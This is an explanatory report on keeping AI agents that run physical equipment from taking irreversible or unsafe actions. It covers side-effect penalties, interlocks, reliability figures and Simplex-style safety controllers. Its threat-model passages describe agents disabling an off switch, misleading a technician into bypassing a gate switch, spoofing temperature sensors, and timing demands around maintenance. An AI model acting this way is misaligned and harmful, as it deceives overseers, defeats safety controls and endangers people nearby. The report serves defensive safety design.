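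A compensating step can also fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rollback hooks among the safeguards that should run alongside an agent, but a rollback that needs nitrogen will not work if the cylinder is empty. The furnace controller should check the nitrogen supply before it lets the ammonia valve open.

### Stop categories and power cuts

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, and the machine coasts to rest or brakes mechanically. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1.

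Category 1 suits the milling cell because the motor can brake a spinning cutter that would otherwise coast for some time. Category 2 is useful when the arm pauses and has to hold its position, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop because a powered arm could start moving again.

Cutting the power is sometimes more dangerous than leaving it on. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power, unless it has a battery or a mechanical catch. Some chemical reactions give off heat and go faster as they get hotter, so they need cooling until they finish. In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the reactor's cooling system had most likely failed, and that the reaction had then run out of control.

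The workshop's furnace has a less obvious version of this problem. Gas shrinks as it cools, losing about 63% of its volume between 520°C and 20°C. If a power cut stops the heaters and closes every gas valve, the falling pressure can draw air through the door seals into the hydrogen. Designers deal with this by choosing the position each valve takes when it loses power. In the furnace, one spring should close the ammonia valve and another should open the nitrogen valve.

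### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a machine or process can remain without causing harm. To choose one, a designer lists what could hurt someone at each step of the job, such as heat, pressure, gas, a raised load or a moving tool. The designer then looks for a condition that controls all of these hazards and checks whether the machine can reach it after losing power, network or gas supply.

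The safe way to stop can change during the job. Before the ammonia valve opens, the furnace is safe with its heaters off and nitrogen keeping the air out. Afterwards, it is safe only once the ammonia is shut off and nitrogen has flushed the chamber. Flushing with five times the chamber's volume takes ten cubic metres of nitrogen, roughly one large cylinder, and the furnace needs more as it cools, so the workshop should keep at least two cylinders connected.

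The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. For a furnace, stopping has to mean going to the safe state. If the agent only stopped acting, every valve would stay where it was and ammonia would keep flowing into the shafts.

Some processes cannot reach a safe state quickly. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted. Similarly, an aircraft in flight must land before it is in a safe state.

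Chemical engineers can sometimes make a process reach a safe state sooner by feeding one ingredient in slowly instead of mixing everything at the start. Only a little unreacted material is then present at any time, so closing the feed valve ends the heating within minutes. Where this is not possible, the plant needs backup cooling or people who can take over. Nobody should give an agent sole charge of a process that stays safe only while the agent keeps working.

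### Formal measures of reversibility

In the examples so far, a person has decided which steps are irreversible. From about 2018, researchers tried to get agents to work this out themselves. Most used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changed its surroundings in ways the task didn't require.

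Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

*R(x; y)* = max E[*γ*ᴺ]

Here *N* is the number of steps the journey takes, *γ* is a discount of at most 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With *γ* = 1, *R* is the best achievable chance of ever getting there.

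An obvious penalty is 1 − *R(s; s′)*, where *s* is the current state and *s′* is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the agent can't get back to the baseline in either case. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states *x* in the set *S*:

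*d(s; s′)* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R(s′; x)* − *R(s; x)*, 0)

Attainable utility replaces "which states can I still reach?" with "how well could I still do at other tasks?" It uses a set of *K* reward functions, and *Vᵢ(s)* is the most that the agent could collect from state *s* under function *i*:

*d(s; s′)* = (1/*K*) Σ |*Vᵢ(s′)* − *Vᵢ(s)*|

To illustrate the difference, suppose a steel block in the milling cell can be a blank, a rough-cut block, a bracket, a plate or scrap. The mill can turn a blank into a rough-cut block and a rough-cut block into a bracket or a plate, and anything can become scrap. The two reward functions reward brackets and plates, with a bracket worth 10 and a plate worth 6. The baseline is an untouched blank, and *γ* = 1.

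| New state | States still reachable | Simple penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough-cut block | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bracket | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Scrap | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |

The simple penalty is the same for a rough cut and a ruined block, but the other two measures distinguish between them. The agent receives its task reward minus *β* times the penalty, where *β* is a weight that somebody has to choose. Under relative reachability with *β* = 5, making the bracket earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent does the work. With *β* = 20, it would earn 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent would leave the block alone.

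The choice of baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with events around it or undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, sushi moves along a belt towards a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, many versions of the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since it would have broken in that world.

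A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, avoided both faults. With it, relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score in all three main tests. The third test required pushing a box without trapping it in a corner, and the simple penalty failed it with every baseline.

A further test gave the agent an off switch that it could disable. When the baseline was never acting, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test their stepwise version there, because that version assumed a world without chance events.

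Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a process without a nearby safe state. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent measured against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, turned attainable utility into a training method. If *a₀* means doing nothing and *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the most the agent could later collect under reward function *i* after taking action *a*, the agent maximises

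*R(s, a)* − *λ* Σ |*Qᵢ(s, a)* − *Qᵢ(s, a₀)*| / Σ *Qᵢ(s, a₀)*

where *R(s, a)* is now the ordinary task reward and *λ* does the job of *β*. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts, even randomly generated reward functions made agents cautious while they still did their tasks, and the method compared well with a reachability method across several gridworlds. This is convenient, because nobody has to list everything worth preserving.

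The exact form of relative reachability doesn't scale beyond such small worlds because it compares every pair of states, and a plant with 30 on/off valves has over a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues also relied on a perfect simulator to find out what would have happened without the agent.

Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues took a cheaper route in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by training a classifier on recordings of an agent's behaviour. The classifier sees two moments from the same recording and guesses which came first:

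*ψ(s, s′)* = P(*s′* came after *s*, given that both occurred)

If two states could occur in either order, *ψ* is near 0.5 and the change between them is probably reversible. If one always comes after the other, as broken glass comes after whole glass, *ψ* is near 1. The agent then avoids actions whose score passes a threshold, or is penalized for taking them. In simple simulated tasks, agents using this method never failed and caused no side effects.

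A fixed order can have causes other than irreversibility. If the workshop always weighs parts before hardening them, weighing looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticizes the classifier for considering only moments close together in time and using one threshold for every situation. A six-week lining repair would fall outside a window of a few hours. The paper replaces the classifier with a running estimate of whether the agent returns to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps. It adds a rollback to that state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a furnace.

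*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other kinds of score and adjusts *λ* while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Such a limit suits scrapped parts, which a workshop can tolerate at some rate, better than ammonia leaks. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The trapped-ion and coating laboratories use none of these measures to decide what their agents may do.

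### When the judgement of reversibility is wrong

An agent may misjudge which steps it can undo, and people misjudge them too. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance leaves designers and operators to decide which actions need approval, and says they should classify actions by likely impact, likelihood and reversibility. This prevents an agent from declaring its own steps harmless, but the classification can still be wrong. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says researchers still need to find out how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Chismon was discussing automated cyber defence, where people can at least inspect the software.

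The cautious approach is to treat an unfamiliar step as irreversible until someone has undone it in a trial. An agent can also ask for help. The method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when a learning robot has reached a state it can't get out of. That keeps the robot from spending hours stuck in a corner, but the request would come too late to prevent a cracked lining.

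Many small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Each heating and cooling cycle returns the furnace to room temperature, yet after several hundred cycles the bricks may crack. Checking one step at a time, as the stepwise penalty does, can miss this. The workshop can instead keep running totals of heating cycles, ammonia used and the cost of returning to the last hold point, and require a new release when any total reaches its limit. If each of 100 steps costs £20 to undo, a limit of £500 stops the agent after 25 steps.

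Adding up the costs of individual actions can miss dangerous combinations. Closing the furnace's nitrogen valve for maintenance does no harm if it is reopened before the ammonia valve opens. But if the agent opens the ammonia valve while the nitrogen valve is closed, the furnace can no longer be returned to a safe state. The controller therefore has to check the furnace's actual condition just before the irreversible step, even if the earlier steps looked harmless.

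Finally, staging takes time, and a late order may lose the workshop money. A trial is worth running when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *T*, where *p* is the chance that the program is wrong, *c* the chance that the trial would reveal the fault, *L* the loss if the faulty program runs and *T* the cost of the trial, including the delay. Suppose the shafts are worth £20,000, the trial costs £600 and it catches nine faults in ten. For a new program with a 10% chance of being wrong, the trial prevents an average loss of £1,800 and is clearly worthwhile. The average falls to £90 for a program that has worked fifty times and has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so the workshop can reasonably skip the trial. The leak test should stay in both cases because it protects people in the room from injury.

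## Physical interlocks and built-in limits

An interlock checks a physical condition, such as a closed gate or a pressure below a set value, and blocks the action if that condition isn't met, whoever ordered it. Because it doesn't rely on examining programs, it can still block a dangerous action if a supervisor or a simulator misses a bad furnace program. But it protects only against hazards its designer thought of, and only while its sensor reads accurately.

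### A guarded robot cell

Suppose the imaginary workshop puts a fence with one gate around its robot arm. The gate has a switch with two separate pairs of contacts, which touch while the gate is shut. Each pair carries a small current to a safety relay, a box of hard-wired logic. The relay controls two contactors, which are heavy electromagnetic switches placed one after the other in the power supply to the arm's motors. When someone opens the gate:

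1. A cam on the gate forces both pairs of contacts apart, even if they have begun to stick.
2. The two currents to the relay stop, and the relay cuts the current to both contactors.
3. Springs pull the contactors open, and the motors lose power.
4. Spring-loaded brakes, which need power to stay off, clamp the arm's joints.

A broken wire or a dead relay cuts power to the arm's motors, just as an open gate does. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power, and the relay detects the fault and prevents a restart. To restart the arm after the gate is shut, someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, where they can see the whole cell. The agent should have no tool that presses this button, because the gate might have swung shut with a person inside. Until then, the agent can still send movement commands to the arm's controller, but the motors have no power.

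Factories with many gates often connect the switches in a chain to use fewer relays, but this can hide a fault. If one pair of contacts short-circuits, only one of the two currents stops when that gate opens, and the relay detects the mismatch. If someone then opens and shuts another gate in the chain, both currents stop and return normally, and the relay may register the fault as cleared. The international standard for interlocks on guards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), now covers how many switches a factory may chain, according to Drives and Controls.

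### Locks, emergency stops and pressure relief

After the power is cut, a machine can still injure anyone who reaches it before it stops. Designers commonly assume people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so if the arm takes half a second to stop, the gate must be at least 0.8 metres from it. A cutter that coasts for ten seconds would need 16 metres, so the milling cell uses guard locking instead, in which a bolt holds the door shut until a sensor detects that the cutter has stopped. A spring pushes the bolt into place and withdrawing it requires power, so the door stays locked during a power cut.

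A lock can trap someone inside a cell large enough to walk into. The 2024 standard calls for a means of escape. It also covers key systems in which a person must take a key out of the machine's start switch to open the gate. If that person carries the key into the cell, neither a colleague nor the agent can start the machine.

An emergency stop button breaks the same circuit as the gate switch and stays down until someone releases it. It helps only if a person sees the danger and reaches the button in time, so it adds to the guards but can't replace them.

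A pressure relief valve works without a person or electricity. A spring presses a disc against an opening in the vessel, and the disc lifts when the force of the gas exceeds the force of the spring, so no command from an agent can hold the valve shut. With a disc of five square centimetres and a spring force of 500 newtons, the valve opens at 10 bar above the outside pressure. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a gas system in which an electronic sensor opens a valve at one pressure, and a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure if the electronics fail. The released gas has to go somewhere safe, so a relief valve on the workshop's ammonia supply would need a pipe to a scrubber.

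### Limits set by the hardware

The owner can also buy equipment that is too weak to do the damage. Suppose the furnace and its contents take one megajoule to warm by one degree. Heating them at 50 degrees an hour takes about 14 kilowatts, and at 500 degrees an hour about 139 kilowatts. With 20-kilowatt heaters, the furnace can't warm by more than 72 degrees an hour on average, whatever the agent writes in the program. However, the owner can't heat faster for jobs where it would be safe, and small heaters don't prevent the bricks from cooling too fast.

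Low gearing limits the speed of a robot arm. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a 20-kilogram arm moving at two metres per second carries 40 joules, compared with 2.5 joules at half a metre per second. But low gearing also multiplies the motor's force, so a slow arm can still crush somebody against a wall. Preventing that takes a smaller motor or a clutch that slips.

The workshop can also limit the arm's reach by bolting it down where it can't touch the ammonia valve or the gate switch, and by fitting steel end stops that keep each joint from turning past a certain angle. The arm can assemble other arms, so it can probably also undo a bolt. The end stops therefore need to be out of its reach or welded in place.

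Limiting the supply works less well for ammonia, because even a very small cylinder would hold enough to hurt someone. Filling the two-cubic-metre furnace at 520°C takes about half a kilogram. If that much escaped into a 200-cubic-metre workshop, the air would contain about 3,700 parts per million of ammonia, over ten times the 300 that American guidance treats as immediately dangerous. A plate with a narrow hole, fitted in the supply pipe, would at least slow a leak in the pipework beyond it, giving the fans and the gas alarm more time.

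### The Therac-25

The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed its successor, the Therac-25, it gave more of these jobs to software and left out some of the hardware, reasoning that hardware interlocks cost money and seemed unnecessary if software already performed the same checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account.

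The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times stronger. The beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at nearly full strength. The software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

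In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry during the roughly eight seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets. One part of the program had already read the old entry and did not reread it, while another part positioned the turntable for the new one. The software did not check that the two agreed, and the screen showed that the beam was ready.

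The machine fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It reported a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensors and made them read low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later. Leveson and Turner recount that the same fault killed another patient at the centre that spring.

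The Therac-20 contained the same bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 there tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. The students were triggering the bug by editing their entries in unusual ways, but a hardware circuit prevented the beam from turning on. Although the two machines differed in other ways too, the comparison clearly shows the value of an interlock.

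AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

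A different bug caused the last of these in January 1987, while AECL and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were still working out how to correct the one found in Tyler. The FDA then demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever had caused it. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers shouldn't remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

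### How people get past guards

Interlocks also fail when people go around them. In July 1984, an American die-casting operator died after a robot pinned him against a steel post. The robot's safety rail had an interlocked gate, but investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) found a 32-inch gap beside the gate and a 19-inch gap at the other end of the rail. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* does not establish whether he walked through a gap or climbed over the rail. He was probably cleaning up scrap metal. Colleagues had previously seen him inside the rail with the robot running, and he had completed a course on robot safety three weeks before the accident.

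The post seems to have been a built-in limit. NIOSH warned that posts meant to stop an out-of-control robot arm can create a place where the robot traps someone. In this case the robot stalled against the man's chest and kept pressing. His colleagues couldn't free him with the robot's handheld controller and had to fetch another from a second robot.

NIOSH thought that the victim's behaviour might have been the major factor, but it also recommended replacing rails with fences, and the employer closed the gaps. Improving the barrier was probably the more useful response, since training had already failed to keep him out. The CDC, the American public health agency, later noted that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry.

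Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* gives secondhand accounts of two earlier deaths. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it, and accidentally started the robot. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would stop the robot. At a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system wasn't working properly, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind. The plant had a procedure for taking the machines out of service, but nobody had taught it to him.

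All three men had ordinary reasons for going in. In the workshop, people have to open the gate to clear jams, and if each opening stops production for twenty minutes, somebody will eventually tape a spare metal tongue into the switch so that it always registers the gate as shut. The ISO standard includes guidance on making this harder, and some switches respond only to a matching coded part. An agent trying to run the arm with the gate open could ask a technician to bypass the switch, perhaps in a work order describing it as faulty.

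### The chance that an interlock fails

Even an interlock that nobody bypasses can fail unnoticed. A contactor may have welded shut months ago, and the fault shows only when someone tests the contactor or needs it to open. Engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety device fails to act when needed.

Suppose dangerous hidden faults occur in a single channel at a rate *λ* per hour, and a test every *T* hours finds and repairs all of them. The chance that the channel has failed *t* hours after a test is about *λt*. This rises from zero to *λT* between tests, so its average is *λT*/2. With one failure per million hours and a yearly test, the average is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or about one failure in 228 demands.

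The workshop could add a second channel, so that either one can stop the machine. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is (*λt*)², and its average over the interval is (*λT*)²/3, or 0.000026. Squaring 0.0044 gives too low a figure, because both channels are most likely to have failed late in the interval.

Real channels share causes of failure, such as a flooded cabinet or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. Let *β* be the share of failures that disable both channels together. The average is then approximately

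((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2

With *β* at 5%, this is 0.000023 + 0.000219, or about 0.00024. That is nine times what it would be if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the most demanding. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges and a fuller version of the formulas.

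| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Example with one failure per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | One channel, tested every four years: 0.018 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One channel, tested yearly: 0.0044 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Two channels, 5% common-cause failures: 0.00024 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Two independent channels: 0.000026 |

Meeting a level's numerical limit is not enough to qualify for it, because the standard also has requirements for design and development. The current edition dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

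A *β* of 5% may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Even for purely mechanical relief valves, they recommended 11%. At the 15% they suggest for pressure and temperature sensors, the two-channel figure rises to 0.00068, which is still within SIL 3.

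Tests also miss some faults. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that gets a full test only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Moving the valve part of the way every three months cuts its probability of failure from 0.032 to 0.015. Doing this every hour would barely reduce it further, because a partial movement can't show whether the valve closes fully.

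The failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the device that acts add up, so the least reliable part largely determines the total. In the 61508 Association's example of an overpressure protection system, the valves account for about four-fifths of the total and the electronic logic for less than 1%. The workshop would therefore gain more from a second ammonia valve than from a better relay.

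### Frequent demands and altered sensors

HSE restricts the simple formula to interlocks that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test. A person running the furnace might reach its temperature limit once in ten years, but an agent trying to finish jobs faster might reach it every day and rely on the interlock to cut the heaters.

A formula quoted by the chip maker Analog Devices covers both cases. With *D* demands a year and *T* now in years, accidents occur at a rate of

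*λ*(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

For the single channel above, one demand per decade leads to an accident about every 2,300 years, and one demand a year leads to one about every 290. With daily demands, the interval is 114 years, which is how often the interlock fails. More frequent demands can't shorten it further, because an accident can't happen until the interlock has failed. Daily demands still make accidents twenty times more frequent than the owner expected, and a yearly test no longer helps, because the agent will almost certainly reach the limit before the test finds the fault.

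Lundteigen and colleagues describe a gas system in which two demands a year require a probability of failure of 0.005, which is SIL 2. Twenty demands a year require 0.0005, which is SIL 3, and would mean testing the electronic protection 36 times a year instead of about four. They consider testing many times a year impractical, partly because the tests wear out the equipment. Designers can instead limit the number of dangerous failures per hour, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of demands. In the process industries, a SIL 2 function with more than one demand a year must also keep working after a single fault, so the workshop's single channel would no longer qualify.

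An agent can also choose when to make a demand. Just before the yearly test, a single channel's chance of having failed is 0.0088, twice the average. An agent that can read the maintenance records might know when a technician has switched off a channel for repair.

Many faults do not occur at random, contrary to the other assumption. An interlock with the wrong temperature limit fails every time, however reliable its parts are. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the main cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them and a change after commissioning in another 20%.

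Deliberate interference is worse because it can defeat every channel at once. The agent could have the arm place a cold block of steel against the furnace's temperature sensors, so that both read low while the bricks overheat. If there is only a 1% chance that the agent finds and uses such a method, the two-channel interlock's probability of failure rises from 0.00024 to about 0.01, and it drops from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Nobody has a sound way to estimate this probability, and it can't be inferred from hardware failure rates.

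### Making interlocks harder to defeat

One response is to measure different quantities. The workshop could combine a temperature sensor with a meter that cuts the heaters after they have used a set amount of electricity. A cold steel block could lower the sensor's reading without affecting the meter. A thermal fuse, which melts at a fixed temperature and breaks the heater circuit, adds protection and has no settings to change. The owner should put the sensors where the arm can't reach them and connect them directly to the interlock, not through any computer the agent can use. If the interlock's logic is programmable, the owner also has to control who can change the program.

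The workshop can also reduce how often the interlock has to act. The ordinary temperature controller should stop heating well below the interlock's limit, and each time the interlock acts, the furnace should stay off until a person has found out why. An agent that keeps reaching the limit then loses production instead of gaining speed. The drawback is that an ordinary fault at night also stops the furnace until someone arrives.

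Extra sensors cause more false trips, in which the interlock stops a machine that was in no danger. If each of two channels trips falsely once in five years and either can stop the furnace, the furnace will trip falsely about once every two and a half years. A false trip partway through the 30-hour hardening run means flushing out the ammonia and cooling 200 shafts, and it puts the bricks through another heating cycle. The method that Lundteigen (2007) describes for the Norwegian oil industry therefore counts the production lost to false trips as well as the chance that the protection fails.

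A common compromise uses three sensors and stops the machine when at least two detect a hazard. One faulty sensor can't stop the furnace or prevent it from stopping. With the same failure rate, yearly tests and 5% common-cause failures, the probability of failure is about 0.00029, slightly higher than the 0.00024 for two channels where either can stop the furnace. The standard's larger common-cause allowance for three sensors raises it to about 0.00039. The workshop also has to buy and test another sensor, and an agent that can fool two of the three can keep the furnace running.

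False trips can also make people stop taking real ones seriously. One therapist who used the Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator in Tyler had learned to press the key that resumed treatment. The workshop can keep the bypass key with the supervisor and make every bypass expire at the end of the shift. But if a faulty sensor trips the furnace every day, replacing it will improve safety more than a stricter rule about the bypass key.

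## Safety controllers that the agent cannot change

A safety controller is separate from the controller that runs a process, and its only task is to keep the process within safe limits or stop it. It can carry out the flushing and slow cooling that bring the workshop's furnace to a safe state, whereas an interlock can only cut the power. The agent runs the furnace until the safety controller takes over, after which the agent's commands have no effect. This works only if the agent can't reprogram the safety controller.

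### A simple controller behind a capable one

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, although nobody can prove that it is safe. A much simpler controller, which engineers have thoroughly verified, can take over. A decision module, also verified, switches control between the two.

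*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but unproven. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program.

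It may be impossible to tell whether a single command to a machine is correct. Simplex therefore checks what state the command would put the machine in, and allows the command if the simple controller could still handle the machine from that state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

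Engineers now often call this approach runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works. The workshop can replace its agent with a newer model without repeating the proof, and the proof holds even if the agent is trying to do damage. This is an advantage over the trapped-ion laboratory's filter, which some disguised scripts got past.

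But the proof covers only the hazards the designer described. The mirror that missed its target by 20% put nobody in danger, so a safety controller would have let the agent make it. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### When to take over

The safety controller has to take over while it can still reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the safety controller can always keep the machine safe, and puts the switch to that controller at the edge of the region.

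For the workshop's robot arm, the edge depends on stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*a*) for speed *v* and braking rate *a*. If the arm has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs up to 0.5 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.05 seconds, the arm could travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. At top speed, it therefore has to start braking 0.6 metres from anything it must not hit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this method as common. Designers shrink the recovery region by the most that the machine's state could change in one time step.

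The rule can be written as follows. Let *x* be the machine's current state, *u* the agent's command, *F(x, u)* the predicted next state and *S* the recovery region. The decision module sends the machine

*u* if *F(x, u)* is in *S*, and *u_b* otherwise

where *u_b* is the simple controller's command. If the machine starts inside *S* and the predictions are accurate, it never leaves, because the module blocks any command that would take it out and the simple controller can always keep it in.

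The furnace's recovery region depends on the nitrogen supply as well as the temperature. If nitrogen is leaking, the safety controller has to end the run while there is still enough left to flush and cool the furnace. It has to do this even if the temperature is exactly right, because by the time something went wrong inside the furnace, too little nitrogen would be left.

Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance for a simple machine, but this is impractical for a complicated one. The decision module can instead simulate the backup controller's response at each step and check that it ends in a known safe state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks to avoid verifying the backup controller in advance. If the backup controller can't find a new safe plan, the machine follows the last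 plan that passed. In simulations with groups of F-16s, the method prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof of safety depends on the checking program and its model of the aircraft.

Checks that need less computation look only one step ahead and rely on calculations made beforehand. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees from these checks are only as accurate as those calculations, and that the checks can be overcautious.

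The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If this happens as soon as the arm is back inside the region, an agent that keeps driving the arm to the edge can make it alternate between full speed and full braking, which wears out the motors. The furnace's safety controller should keep control until a person releases it, as with the interlock.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

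The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-documented system in service, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g (five times the force of gravity), and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

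In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft to prevent these crashes. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the total may be higher now. AFRL also says the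 system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. The saves are good evidence that the takeover works in ordinary flying, but confirming the 98% figure would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent.

More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft. Taiwan planned to start adding it to its F-16Vs in July 2026 and finish before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Israel will also fit it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

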